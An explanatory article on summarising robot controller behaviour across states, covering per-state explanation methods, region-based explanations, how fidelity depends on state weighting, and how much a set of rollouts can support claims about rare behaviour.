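# Summarising how a robot behaves across situations, whatever its task or internal design

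## Robot controllers, states and the idea of a behaviour summary

A robot controller is the part of a robot that repeatedly takes in a description of the current situation and picks the next action, for as long as the robot runs. A behaviour summary is a short account, in words or pictures, of what a controller does across many situations, such as "the robot stops whenever a person comes close" or "the robot never lets an unscanned part go by". People who work beside robots need these summaries to predict what a robot will do, because they usually cannot read its program. Engineers need them because a controller tends to cover far more situations than anyone could check one by one. The research draws on robotics, reinforcement learning (training a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results) and explainable AI (the study of how to make the decisions of AI systems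 understandable to people).

### States, regions and controllers

A state is a list of values that describes a robot and its surroundings at one moment, and the state space is the set of all states the robot could be in. For example, a robot arm beside a conveyor belt might scan each part that passes under its camera, let sound parts go by and push faulty ones into a bin. People sometimes walk up to the belt. Four values are enough to describe this robot's state: the part under the camera (none, unscanned, sound or faulty), the position of the arm (100 possibilities), the speed of the belt (10 settings) and the distance to the nearest person (20 steps of a quarter of a metre, the last of which also covers anyone farther away). The state space therefore has 4 × 100 × 10 × 20 = 80,000 states. If the robot also tracks the distance to a second person, it has 1.6 million.

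A region is a set of states that one description covers. For example, "a person is within half a metre" is true at two of the twenty distance steps, whatever the arm and the belt are doing, so it covers a tenth of the state space, or 8,000 states. A predicate is a test like this one, which has a meaning in words and is either true or false in any given state.

The controller, also called a policy in the literature, maps each state to an action. The inspection robot has four actions: wait, scan, push and stop. Some controllers allow more than one action in a state. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) defines a controller as a map from each state to a set of permitted actions, while *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) works with policies that return a probability for each action. A controller with a memory, such as one that stops the arm after three faulty parts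 in a row, can take different actions in the same state. Ashok and colleagues point out that the contents of a finite memory can be counted as part of the state, which makes the definition fit such controllers but enlarges the state space.

Real robots seldom have access to the state itself, only to observations, meaning whatever their sensors pick up. A person behind a pillar is part of the state but may not appear in the observation, so Admoni and colleagues define the policy over observations. A description such as "it stops when a person is near" may therefore be false, even if the robot does stop when its sensors register a person nearby.

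A rollout is one run of the controller from a starting state, on the real robot or in a simulator. The sequence of states and actions it produces is a trajectory. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute rollout of the inspection robot visits at most 600 of its 80,000 states.

Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states, the actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward, which is a number for how good it is to take that action in that state. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a model is Markov if the next state depends only on the present state and action. The action value, written Q(s,a), is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then following a given controller, often the best possible one.

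*Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of MIT course notes, describes an unreliable factory machine with buttons to wash, paint and eject an object. Painting a clean object works with probability 0.8. Ejecting a painted object earns 10 points, ejecting an unpainted one earns nothing, and every other press loses 3. With a clean object inside and two presses left, painting has an action value of −3 + 0.8 × 10 = 5, ejecting has 0 and washing has −3, so the best controller paints.

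### One behaviour, different internals

Three teams could build the inspection robot's controller in three ways. The first might write rules by hand: if a person is within half a metre, stop; otherwise scan an unscanned part, push a faulty one, and wait in all other cases. The second might let a simulated robot try actions until it has an action value for every action in every state, then store these values in a table of 80,000 rows. The robot would then take the action with the highest value in the row for its current state. The third might train a neural network, a large formula with thousands of adjustable numbers (its weights), which takes the four values of the state and returns a score for each action.

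If the training goes well, all three controllers pick the same action in each of the 80,000 states, but their internal designs have almost nothing in common. The rule that the robot stops when a person is within half a metre is the first line of the hand-written program. It takes up 8,000 rows of the table, and there may be no single weight in the network that corresponds to it. All three controllers still follow the rule, and one can confirm this from their actions alone.

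Exact matches of this sort exist outside toy examples. Ashok and colleagues started with a cruise-control program that keeps a car from hitting the one in front, which an automatic design tool had produced as a 418 MB lookup table with 300,000 lines. They rewrote the same controller as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, with only 11 nodes. Their software can also export such trees as nested if-else statements. The tree was clear enough to lead them to a bug in the original model of the cars.

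More often, the new controller matches the old one closely but not exactly. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) worked on a system that tells an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or that it is clear of conflict. The original controller was a table of scores for 120 million states. It needed over 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers, so they trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores. The network gave different advice from the table in 2.02% of the states, or about 2.4 million. In 1.5 million simulated encounters it was, if anything, slightly safer, with about 1.3 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.5 for the table. Still, a description that someone had checked against the table could be wrong about the network in any of the states where their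 advice differs. When an engineer replaces a controller's internals, somebody therefore has to check the description again on the new controller, even if the description never refers to those internals.

### The gap that Hayes and Shah described

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, approached the problem through human-robot teamwork. People who work together rely on shared expectations, but a human and a robot are unlikely to have a common language in which to form them. Even a co-worker who can read the control code may learn little from it about how the robot behaves, particularly if the controller was produced by statistical training, and may be unable to find the parts relevant to their shared work.

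Hayes and Shah objected that existing methods justified only single decisions, such as why a robot's arm had just stopped. None summarised what a robot does across whole regions of its state space independently of both its task and its controller's internal representation. Combining explanations of single decisions would not provide a usable summary either. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, observe that even a robot able to explain every one of its actions would produce far more detail than a user could take in.

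Independence from the task means that the same procedure works for an inspection arm, a delivery robot and a drone. The program in *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) lacks this independence. It turns a mobile robot's route into English, and it needs a map with labelled rooms and corridors and a route made of straight stretches and turning points, so it can't describe an arm that stays at a conveyor belt. The method of Admoni and colleagues, which has a language model write the summary, is general in outline, but it assumes a "captioner" that turns each observation and action into a phrase. For their experiments in simple grid worlds, they wrote the captioning rules themselves. Even when the procedure is task-independent, someone who knows the task usually has to supply the vocabulary.

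A method that does not depend on the controller's internal representation works with the hand-written rules, the table and the network alike. Hayes and Shah tried their system, which answers questions about a controller in sentences, on controllers built from conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network. A factory with robots from several makers could use one such method for all of them, and could compare a robot's behaviour before and after an update that replaced its controller entirely. However, a method that ignores the internals provides information only about the states in which somebody has observed the controller. Someone who reads a short hand-written program can quickly see that the rule about people has no exceptions. Without reading the program, they would have to try all 8,000 states to be equally sure.

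Sakai and Nagai argue that a description of behaviour is not enough. Making a learned policy transparent, they say, only reveals which action the robot takes in each state, and such a robot can give no better reason for an action than that it should maximise the total reward. They want robots that explain their purposes. In their example, a user asks for a cold drink and wonders why the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. From a behaviour summary, the user could learn in advance that the robot goes to the pantry whenever the refrigerator has no drinks. The summary need not mention that the user's brother drank the last one this morning. A co-worker at a conveyor belt mostly needs to predict what the robot will do, and for that the rule about the refrigerator matters more than the story about the brother. The objection is stronger when someone has to decide whether the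 robot is doing the right thing.

Nearly a decade later, the gap has only partly closed. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) lists Hayes and Shah's work among several ways to convey an overall policy, but still counts how to communicate a complex policy or plan to a user as an open question. It also finds that researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics have mostly developed their explanation methods separately. By its account, all of these methods could in principle apply in the neighbouring fields, so their dependence on one kind of controller often comes from habit and from what information was available.

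### What a method needs to have access to

How independent a method is depends on what access it requires. With full black-box access, the user can run the controller and watch what it does, but does not read its code or weights. In the most permissive case, the user can also choose the starting state. For example, they can place a simulated person a quarter of a metre from the belt while the arm is halfway through a push, and see whether the arm stops. The user can then test any gap in the summary directly.

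A log gives much less information, since it only records the states or observations, and the actions that followed, from past runs. If nobody came within half a metre of the belt during the week of the log, it contains no evidence about those 8,000 states, and someone who has only the log cannot collect any. Some methods combine the two. Admoni and colleagues run each controller in its simulated environment for 50 episodes and record the captioned observations and actions, along with the reward so far. The language model then works from this log and a prompt describing the environment, without querying the controller. This second step would work just as well on a log someone else had collected.

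Other methods use program variables, the named quantities inside the robot's software, such as one that records whether the camera has detected a part. These are convenient because a programmer has already given them meaningful names. A hand-written controller has many of them, but a network that goes straight from camera pixels to motor commands may have none.

Action values show how much a choice matters, which actions alone do not. The aircraft table holds five scores for each state, one per advisory, and Julian and colleagues report that in many states the best and second-best scores are close together. The scores distinguish these near-ties from states in which the wrong turn would be disastrous. The inspection robot's hand-written rules contain no such scores. Someone with a simulator could estimate them by forcing each action once in a given state and averaging the reward over many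 rollouts, but that takes a great deal of simulation and requires a reward function that somebody has already written. A method that requires action values therefore gives up some of the independence that Hayes and Shah asked for, even if it uses none of the controller's weights.

### Summary and narration

Roboticists also use the word "summary" for accounts of what a robot has done. Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, define verbalization as "summarization of and question answering about a robot's past". An early example is a program by Rosenthal and colleagues that describes a robot's route. At its simplest setting, it produces sentences like "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left". Users can ask for landmarks instead of distances, for only one part of the building, or for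 more or less detail.

The newer systems handle far longer stretches of time. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) built a memory for the humanoid robot ARMAR-7 that lets it answer questions such as "Where did you put my keys?" They tested it on 20.5 hours of recordings and then ran it live for several weeks. A robot that stores everything soon runs out of room, so the memory drops details that its users have shown no interest in. This cut its size by 45%.

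All of this is narration: it describes one trajectory, and a complete log is enough to check whether it is true. A behaviour summary describes what the controller would do, including in states that have never come up, so testing it takes further runs or an inspection of the controller itself. Narration can also cover the future. Rosenthal and colleagues' program can describe a planned route as easily as a finished one, but a planned route is still a single trajectory, and the description doesn't indicate which way the robot will go if it finds a corridor blocked.

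People draw general conclusions from single runs. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) describe a gap between what a robot has learned and what its human teacher thinks it has learned, and note that watching the robot repeatedly reveals only parts of what it has learned. Suppose the inspection arm stopped five times last week, each time with a person close by and the belt at full speed. A worker who read an accurate narration of all five stops might conclude that the arm stops for people, when in fact it stops for them only when the belt is at full speed. The worker would discover the mistake when the belt ran more slowly and the arm did not stop for someone nearby.

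## Why explanations of single decisions do not describe the whole controller

The worker who wrongly concluded that the inspection arm always stops for people might have asked why it stopped. An accurate and useful answer could still have left the worker with the same mistaken belief. Such an answer is a per-state explanation, an account of why a controller chose one action in one state, and researchers have many ways to produce one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts their methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of actions, or one action in one state.

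### What each explanation contains

A saliency map is a heat map of the controller's input, usually an image, showing which parts most influenced the chosen action. A program can make one by blurring a small patch of the image, measuring how much the network's action scores change, and repeating this for every patch. Other programs mask whole objects, or use the network's weights to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. If the inspection robot used camera images, the map for a decision to stop might highlight the person beside the belt.

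A minimal sufficient explanation justifies an action by the rewards it leads to. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, start from the fact that the total reward to expect from a state is a sum of terms. Each term multiplies a reward r by λ, the number of times the controller can expect to collect it. Their program looks for the fewest terms that prove the chosen action best. It ranks the terms by how much they contribute, adds them one at a time, and assumes the lowest possible reward for everything it has left out. It stops at the first k terms for which

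λ₁r₁ + … + λₖrₖ + (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) × r_min > Q(s,a) for every other action a.

The factory machine that washes, paints and ejects objects is an example. With a clean object inside and two presses left, a controller that paints first can expect to eject a painted object 0.8 times, for 8 points. The other 1.2 presses can lose at most 3 points each, or 3.6 in total. Painting first is therefore worth at least 4.4 points on average, more than the 0 points for ejecting at once, so one term is enough to explain the choice. The program then fills in a fixed template, roughly "painting is the best action because it is likely to lead to an ejected painted object about 0.8 times, which is higher than any other action".

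Khan and colleagues tried this on a system that recommends courses to university students and on one that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. The explanations were short, needing at most two terms for the course adviser across 182 starting states and at most six of 19 terms for the hand-washing system across 382 starting states. However, the program requires the rewards and the probabilities of each action's effects, which black-box access does not provide.

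A counterfactual explanation gives a similar state in which the controller would have acted differently, ideally the one that needs the smallest change. For example, the arm stopped with a person half a metre away, but would have kept pushing if the person had been three quarters of a metre away. Anyone who can run the controller in states they choose can search for such cases. However, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari console games.

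### From one state to the whole controller

None of these explanations shows which other situations it applies to. A saliency map that highlights the person is consistent with a controller that stops for people at every belt speed and with one that does so only at full speed. The counterfactual about three quarters of a metre can't distinguish the two either, because it changes the distance but not the belt speed. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear formula to a model's outputs around one input, has the same limitation. The survey *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that the range of inputs such a formula covers is "not entirely clear", especially in regions without data.

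Explaining the decision in every state is impractical for all but the smallest controllers. Thirty yes-or-no variables give 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. At one explanation per second, reading them all would take 34 years without a break. The course adviser has 117.4 million states. The program of Khan and colleagues takes about a second per explanation, so it would need 3.7 years to write them all.

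A random sample of explanations can easily miss rare behaviour. If a controller does something dangerous in one state out of 10,000, someone who reads explanations of 300 randomly chosen states has a 97% chance of missing it.

A user who asks about particular states instead must already know which ones matter. People tend to ask about things that have already happened and surprised them. The worker who had only seen the belt at full speed had no reason to ask about a slow one. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, met this problem when designing an experiment to compare explanations of single decisions with summaries. They could not set up a group that saw only the explanations, because somebody first had to choose which decisions to explain.

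Even a complete set of explanations would leave out effects that build up over time. Suppose the arm needs three seconds to push a part off the belt and has to start again after every stop. If someone walks past every two seconds, the arm never finishes a push, and every faulty part goes by. Each decision still has a good explanation, because the arm started to push when the part was faulty and stopped when a person was near. An engineer who watched a one-minute rollout would quickly notice the problem. Minimal sufficient explanations do cover future events, and a low expected number of binned parts would be a clue, but they give totals without the order of events.

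*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation of a single decision as a set of inputs that, as long as they keep their values, guarantee the network picks the same action whatever the other inputs are. Explaining each step of a run separately and joining the results gives a correct explanation of the run, but it can be longer than necessary because it ignores how one step leads to the next. In the paper's toy example, one input always carries over unchanged from the first step to the second. Fixing it at the first step is enough to guarantee both actions, but the joined explanation lists it twice.

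### What people conclude from saliency maps

People often generalise from saliency maps without testing their conclusions. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing networks that 11 papers had based on such maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the network had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

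Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this sort in versions of Atari games whose contents they could rearrange. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, one trained network learned to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim at it. The saliency map is bright around the tunnel, but when they moved the tunnel sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the bright area did not reliably move with it, and the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

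In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the saliency maps showed the displayed score as nearly as important as the player's own figure, so the researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the network's play to very different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. No one could have told from the maps alone which changes did the most harm. The maps also did not tend to mark nearby enemies more strongly than distant ones, although that pattern had seemed present when the researchers looked at them. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable as evidence for them.

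*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that researchers still typically make maps for a single network in a few situations and interpret them by eye. It counts only two earlier studies that analysed the maps systematically. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) presents VisionMask, which learns to produce a separate map for each action. VisionMask was more faithful to the network than five other methods in six test environments and helped people understand the network's decisions, but each of its maps still covers only one state.

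Huber and colleagues measured how much saliency maps add once the states have been chosen. They trained three networks to play Pacman with different rewards: the normal game score, points only for eating power pills (which let Pacman eat the ghosts), and the normal score with a penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched a short video of each network playing, built around five moments. For half of them, the moments were drawn at random from recorded games, so common situations appeared most often. The other half saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that favours varied situations in which the choice of action matters a lot. Within each half, some participants also saw a saliency map overlaid in green on the game.

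Participants then picked the objects that mattered most to each network's strategy and described the strategy in words. For each pair of networks, they also chose the one they would rather have play for them, and they received a bonus if it was the better player.

| Moments shown | Saliency maps | Better player chosen | Score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
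| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.5 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

The choice of moments made a larger difference than adding maps. It significantly improved the object scores with and without maps, and the choice between players when there were no maps. Adding maps produced no significant improvement in any of the four comparisons. The rise from 54% to 65% came closest to significance (p = 0.062). Among people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV moments, those with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the strategies, averaging 2.13 points against 1.50, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088).

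Some of this may be due to how the maps were presented. Participants found the green patches hard to follow in a video, and most did not mention them when justifying their answers. The maps also barely changed from one action to another, a weakness that VisionMask addresses. The few participants with a background in AI chose the better player more often with maps than without, though there were only four or five of them in each group. Huber and colleagues suggest that raw heat maps may suit people who debug controllers better than people who use them. Better maps might well have helped more, but somebody would still have had to choose which five moments to show.

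### Predicting a robot in an entrance hall

Counterfactuals seem a more promising basis for prediction, since they describe a second state as well as the first. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, tested this on a real robot in the entrance hall of a university building, for eight hours a day over four days. The robot tried to get passers-by to talk to it. Its hand-written controller scored each person on how engaged they seemed, judging by their distance and gaze, and on how confident the robot was that it had detected them properly. The robot waved at the person with the highest score if that score passed a threshold. Otherwise it made a general greeting, or did nothing if it detected nobody.

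When someone touched the robot's screen, it showed a picture of the moment of its last decision. One group of participants read only what the robot had done, for example that it had tried to get Person A to talk to it. A second group also read a reason, such as that Person A was looking at it. A third group read the action, the reason and a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have tried Person B if Person A had not been looking. The program found these reasons by adjusting one variable at a time until the decision changed, which gave a threshold such as "closer than 3 metres".

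All participants then imagined another person, Bob, in the scene and predicted what the robot would do if, for example, Bob were farther away. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. Love and colleagues had 92 participants after excluding repeat visitors. Those who read only the decision averaged 0.06, those who also read a reason averaged 0.23, and those who read the reason and the counterfactual averaged 0.03. The reason alone raised scores significantly, but adding the counterfactual removed the benefit.

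The researchers could not establish why. The longer text may have been too much to take in, or it may have given people false ideas about the robot's wishes, for instance that it would have preferred to talk to Person B and had settled for Person A. The effects were small, and answers varied widely within each group. The type of explanation accounted for about 7% of the variation. The test was also easy, since the question about Bob always concerned the variable that the explanation had just mentioned, yet even the best group scored far below perfect. The robot's entire behaviour can be summarised in two or three sentences, but no group received such a summary, so it remains unknown whether one would have worked better.

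Explanations have helped people predict behaviour much more in other settings. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which people watched part of a run and predicted the next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The new method's explanations raised the odds of a correct prediction at least fourfold compared with no explanation or either of two simpler kinds, and helped about as much as explanations by human experts. But the participants were predicting the next step of a run they had just watched, which is much easier than predicting what the controller will do in an unfamiliar region.

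### Finding faults and contesting decisions

For some purposes, a person only wants to know about one state. When a robot fails, the engineer already knows where to look, and a summary of its other behaviour may only get in the way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw an earlier situation altered so that the controller would have taken the action they had expected. Seeing this made them significantly better at identifying what in the surroundings had caused the failure.

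In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for a home robot that fetches objects, carries messages and recommends pizzas. Each part of the robot's software has its own explainer. The explainer for the pizza recommender uses LIME to find the ingredient that most influenced the recommendation, and the one for asking people for help uses counterfactuals. When a user asks why something happened, a selector passes the question to the explainer for the part that failed. Across 180 combinations of situation and question, the system identified the true cause significantly more often than one language model given all the information.

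People who want to contest a decision also need reasons that apply to their own case. Khan and colleagues showed computer science students the course adviser's recommendations and explanations. The students initially disagreed with 26 of 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those cases. In most of the others, they objected that the program had no information about something they cared about, such as their career plans. That is a sound reason to reject the advice, and they could give it because the explanation showed which goals the program had considered. Many also wanted to know why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so the researchers extended the program to compare the two. Hayes and Shah's system can also answer questions about why the robot didn't do something.

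### Explanations that carry a region with them

Some newer explanations state how widely they apply. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposes anchors, which are rules that hold in the state being explained and nearly always lead to the same output. An anchor's precision is the share of the states it covers in which the output stays the same, and its coverage is the share of all states to which it applies. When the hand-written inspection controller stops for a person a quarter of a metre away, the rule "a person is within half a metre" has a precision of 100% and covers 10% of the state space. The rule "a person is within a quarter of a metre and the belt is at full speed" is just as precise but covers only 0.5%. *MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the goal as finding the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach the required precision with high probability. The program estimates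 precision from samples, so the result depends on which states it samples.

The explanations of Bassan and colleagues also describe regions, but with a proof instead of an estimate. In the same state, fixing the person's distance at a quarter of a metre guarantees that the robot stops in all 4,000 states with that distance. However, the software needs the network's weights, and the time needed to check a guarantee can grow exponentially with the network's size.

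*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) needs only black-box access to the controller. The user lists the variables that make up a state. The distance between two states is the sum of the changes in the numerical variables, plus one for each other variable that differs, such as the type of part under the camera. Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is one. The program starts from the state in question and runs the controller in every neighbouring state. It goes on to a state's neighbours only if the action there is the same as in the starting state. The states found with the same action form the robustness region, a connected set around the starting state. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. The result is exact because the program runs the controller itself and not a surrogate model.

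They tested it on a simulated taxi that collects a passenger from one of four stands on a five-by-five grid and drives to another, a task with 500 states. When the taxi was at the passenger's stand, the trained network picked the passenger up, and the region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger one step changed the action, as it should. On the way to a passenger, the trained network drove south, and the region contained 125 states. A half-trained version drove north, away from the passenger, and its region contained only the starting state, so any change to that state would have altered the decision. Region size can therefore help an engineer find fragile decisions, though a small region is not a fault when the action requires precision.

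Four such regions would cover the whole state space of the hand-written inspection controller: one of 8,000 states with the action "stop", two of 18,000 each with "scan" and "push", and one of 36,000 with "wait". But the program returns each region as a set of states, so somebody still has to work out that all 8,000 "stop" states have a person within half a metre. Finding a region also takes at least one run of the controller for every state in it. With thirty yes-or-no variables, a region that covers a quarter of the state space would take at least 268 million runs. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a faster version that stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals, but it does not return the whole region.

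Regions also divide behaviour where a person would not. The taxi picks up passengers at all four stands, but these cases cannot belong to one region, because any path of single steps from one stand to another passes through states in which the taxi and the passenger are apart. A person would describe all four as "it picks up the passenger when it reaches them". Conversely, the 125 states in which the taxi drives south include many combinations of passenger and destination, and "it drives south" does not distinguish states in which the taxi is on its way to fetch someone from those in which it already has a passenger.

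## What a behaviour summary has to capture

"It picks up the passenger when it reaches them" is a better description of the simulated taxi than a list of four separate regions, because it is shorter and still correct at every stand. Hayes and Shah likewise wanted descriptions of a controller to be accurate, succinct and legible to a co-worker. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the conference paper on SySLLM, instead lists coverage, parsimony and fidelity.

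Parsimony is much the same as succinctness, and fidelity is similar to accuracy. Hayes and Shah's list has no equivalent of coverage, perhaps because their system answers questions the user chooses, one at a time. The newer list omits legibility, but the summaries it applies to are in plain English anyway.

Admoni and colleagues use fidelity to mean agreement with a set of recorded runs, and coverage to mean including the behaviours that recur in them. If nobody came near the belt during the week of recording, the log cannot contradict a claim about how the robot behaves when people are near it. A stricter standard compares the summary with the controller itself. Coverage is then the share of relevant states for which the summary makes a prediction, and fidelity is how often those predictions match what the controller does.

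Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, add that users should be able to choose how long and thorough the summary is. Their summaries are diagrams that group similar states, and using fewer groups makes them easier to read but less accurate. Saulières asks only for a "reasonable length" with enough information.

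Most controllers cannot be summarised briefly without losing some detail. There are 4⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, ways to assign four actions to the inspection robot's 80,000 states. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only about 2¹³²⁹ different texts of 100 words, so hardly any of the possible controllers has an exact description of that length. The hand-written controller has one because its programmers thought in terms of a few rules, but a trained network may not have one.

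### Fidelity depends on how the states are weighted

Give each state s a weight d(s), so that all the weights add up to 1. Let m(s) be 1 if the summary predicts the controller's action in s, and 0 if it does not. The weighted fidelity is

F = Σ d(s) × m(s), summed over all states s.

The summary "the robot scans unscanned parts, pushes faulty ones and otherwise waits" leaves out the rule about people. For the hand-written controller, it is therefore right whenever nobody is within half a metre and wrong whenever somebody is. If people are this close 2% of the time, the summary's fidelity is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98 when states are weighted by how often they occur, but 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 when the two regions are weighted equally.

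Other weightings are just as defensible. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes an experiment in which every action came up equally often among the test states. Applying that weighting to the inspection robot would give its stops a quarter of the weight.

| What counts equally | Weight of states with a person nearby | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Each moment of operation | 0.02 | 0.98 |
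| Each state | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Each of the four actions | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Each of the two regions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The summary and the controller are the same in all four rows. The choice of d is a judgement about what matters, and someone responsible for the factory's output may reasonably choose differently from someone who works beside the arm. Reporting each region separately (100% with nobody nearby, 0% with somebody nearby) avoids hiding that judgement in one number, although somebody still has to choose the regions.

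Weights based on frequency can also go out of date. If workers start to believe the arm always stops for them, they may stand closer to it, which would make the rare states common.

The formula counts a missing prediction as wrong. "The robot stops when a person is within half a metre" is correct whenever it applies, but it applies for only 2% of the robot's working time, so as the whole summary it has a fidelity of 0.02. A co-worker would probably still prefer it to the sentence that scored 0.98. It therefore helps to report both coverage and the fidelity within the states covered.

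Controllers that act partly at random need a different measure. If a controller chooses among four actions with equal probability, no prediction of a single action can be right more than 25% of the time. "It acts at random" summarises this controller perfectly, but the formula can't reflect that. One can instead compare the predicted probability of each action with its actual probability.

### Overstatement and understatement

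A summary overstates an action if it predicts the action in situations where it does not occur, and understates it if it omits situations where it does. Suppose three summaries of the hand-written controller differ only in the distance at which the arm supposedly stops for a person. The correct distance is half a metre.

| Stated distance | Actual stops predicted | Overstatement: predicted stops that do not occur | Understatement: stops left out |
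|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a metre | 4,000 states | 0 | 4,000 states |
| Half a metre | 8,000 states | 0 | 0 |
| Three quarters of a metre | 8,000 states | 4,000 states | 0 |

The first and third summaries are each wrong in 4,000 of the 80,000 states, so both have a fidelity of 0.95 if every state has equal weight. But a worker who trusts the third may reach towards a moving arm from three quarters of a metre away, while one who trusts the first will only be surprised that the arm stops so early. For a dangerous action such as pushing, it is worse to understate when the action happens than to overstate it, because the worker needs to know every situation in which the arm might swing out.

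Words such as "whenever" and "only when" change what would make a summary false. "The arm stops whenever a person is near" is false if the arm ever keeps moving with a person near, while "the arm stops only when a person is near" is false if it ever stops with nobody near. A reader could easily take "the arm stops when a person is near" to mean both.

Two standard measures, precision and recall, capture the errors separately. Precision, as with anchors, is the share of predicted stops that occur, and recall is the share of real stops that the summary predicts. The third summary has 67% precision and 100% recall, while the first has 100% precision and 50% recall.

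Admoni and colleagues applied the same idea to whole statements. They split their summaries into individual claims and compared these with claims that graduate students had written after watching a two-minute video of each controller. Precision and recall both averaged 0.84. The students unanimously rejected one claim, that a controller in a maze often checked for walls around it. However, the scores measure agreement with people who had seen little of each controller. If the students and the language model both missed a rare behaviour, the scores would not show it.

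### How much a set of runs can support

Nobody can calculate a summary's fidelity exactly if there are too many states to try, so most claims about a controller rest on a sample of rollouts. Claims that a controller never does something are the hardest to support.

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of rollouts, the probability that it does not appear in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the behaviour does not appear in n rollouts, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on its rate, because at any higher rate the chance of not seeing it would have been less than 5%.

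If the inspection arm never pushes a sound part off the belt in 300 one-minute rollouts, it could still do so in up to 1% of future rollouts. Over an eight-hour shift of 480 minutes, that would be almost five pushes. To lower the bound to one push in 250 shifts, an engineer would need 360,000 rollouts without a push. That is 250 days of continuous operation, which is feasible only in a simulator that runs much faster than real time.

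The bound requires the rollouts to be independent. A one-minute rollout contains 600 decisions, but consecutive states are so similar that these amount to far fewer than 600 independent tests. The bound also applies only to the kind of situation in the sample. If nobody stood near the belt in any of the 300 rollouts, it doesn't cover that case, and another 300 rollouts with a person close by would give a separate bound for it.

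Published summaries often rest on fewer runs. For Crafter, a game of survival and tool-making, Admoni and colleagues recorded five episodes per controller. The approximation 3/n is poor for so few episodes, but the exact calculation shows that a behaviour absent from all five could still occur in up to 45% of episodes at this level of confidence. Five episodes are enough to notice that a controller gathers wood, but not to claim that it never does something. A careful summary would replace "the arm never pushes a sound part" with "the arm pushed no sound parts in 300 simulated minutes, all with the area around the belt empty".

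### What belongs in a summary

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched short videos of household robots or read lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The most common questions were about details of how the robot carried out the task (21.4%), what it was capable of (12.6%) and how well it had performed (10.7%). Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer their questions, and gave the highest ratings to those about hypothetical situations and about how the robot makes sure it acts correctly. Questions about why the robot had done something, which most research on explanation deals with, got the second-lowest ratings.

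These results support the case for behaviour summaries, since questions about hypothetical situations concern states that have not come up. But participants rated only questions they had thought of themselves, and none of them had to live with the robot. Novices asked more about simple facts, while people who knew robots asked more about difficult situations, so a novice may not know to ask for the information that matters most.

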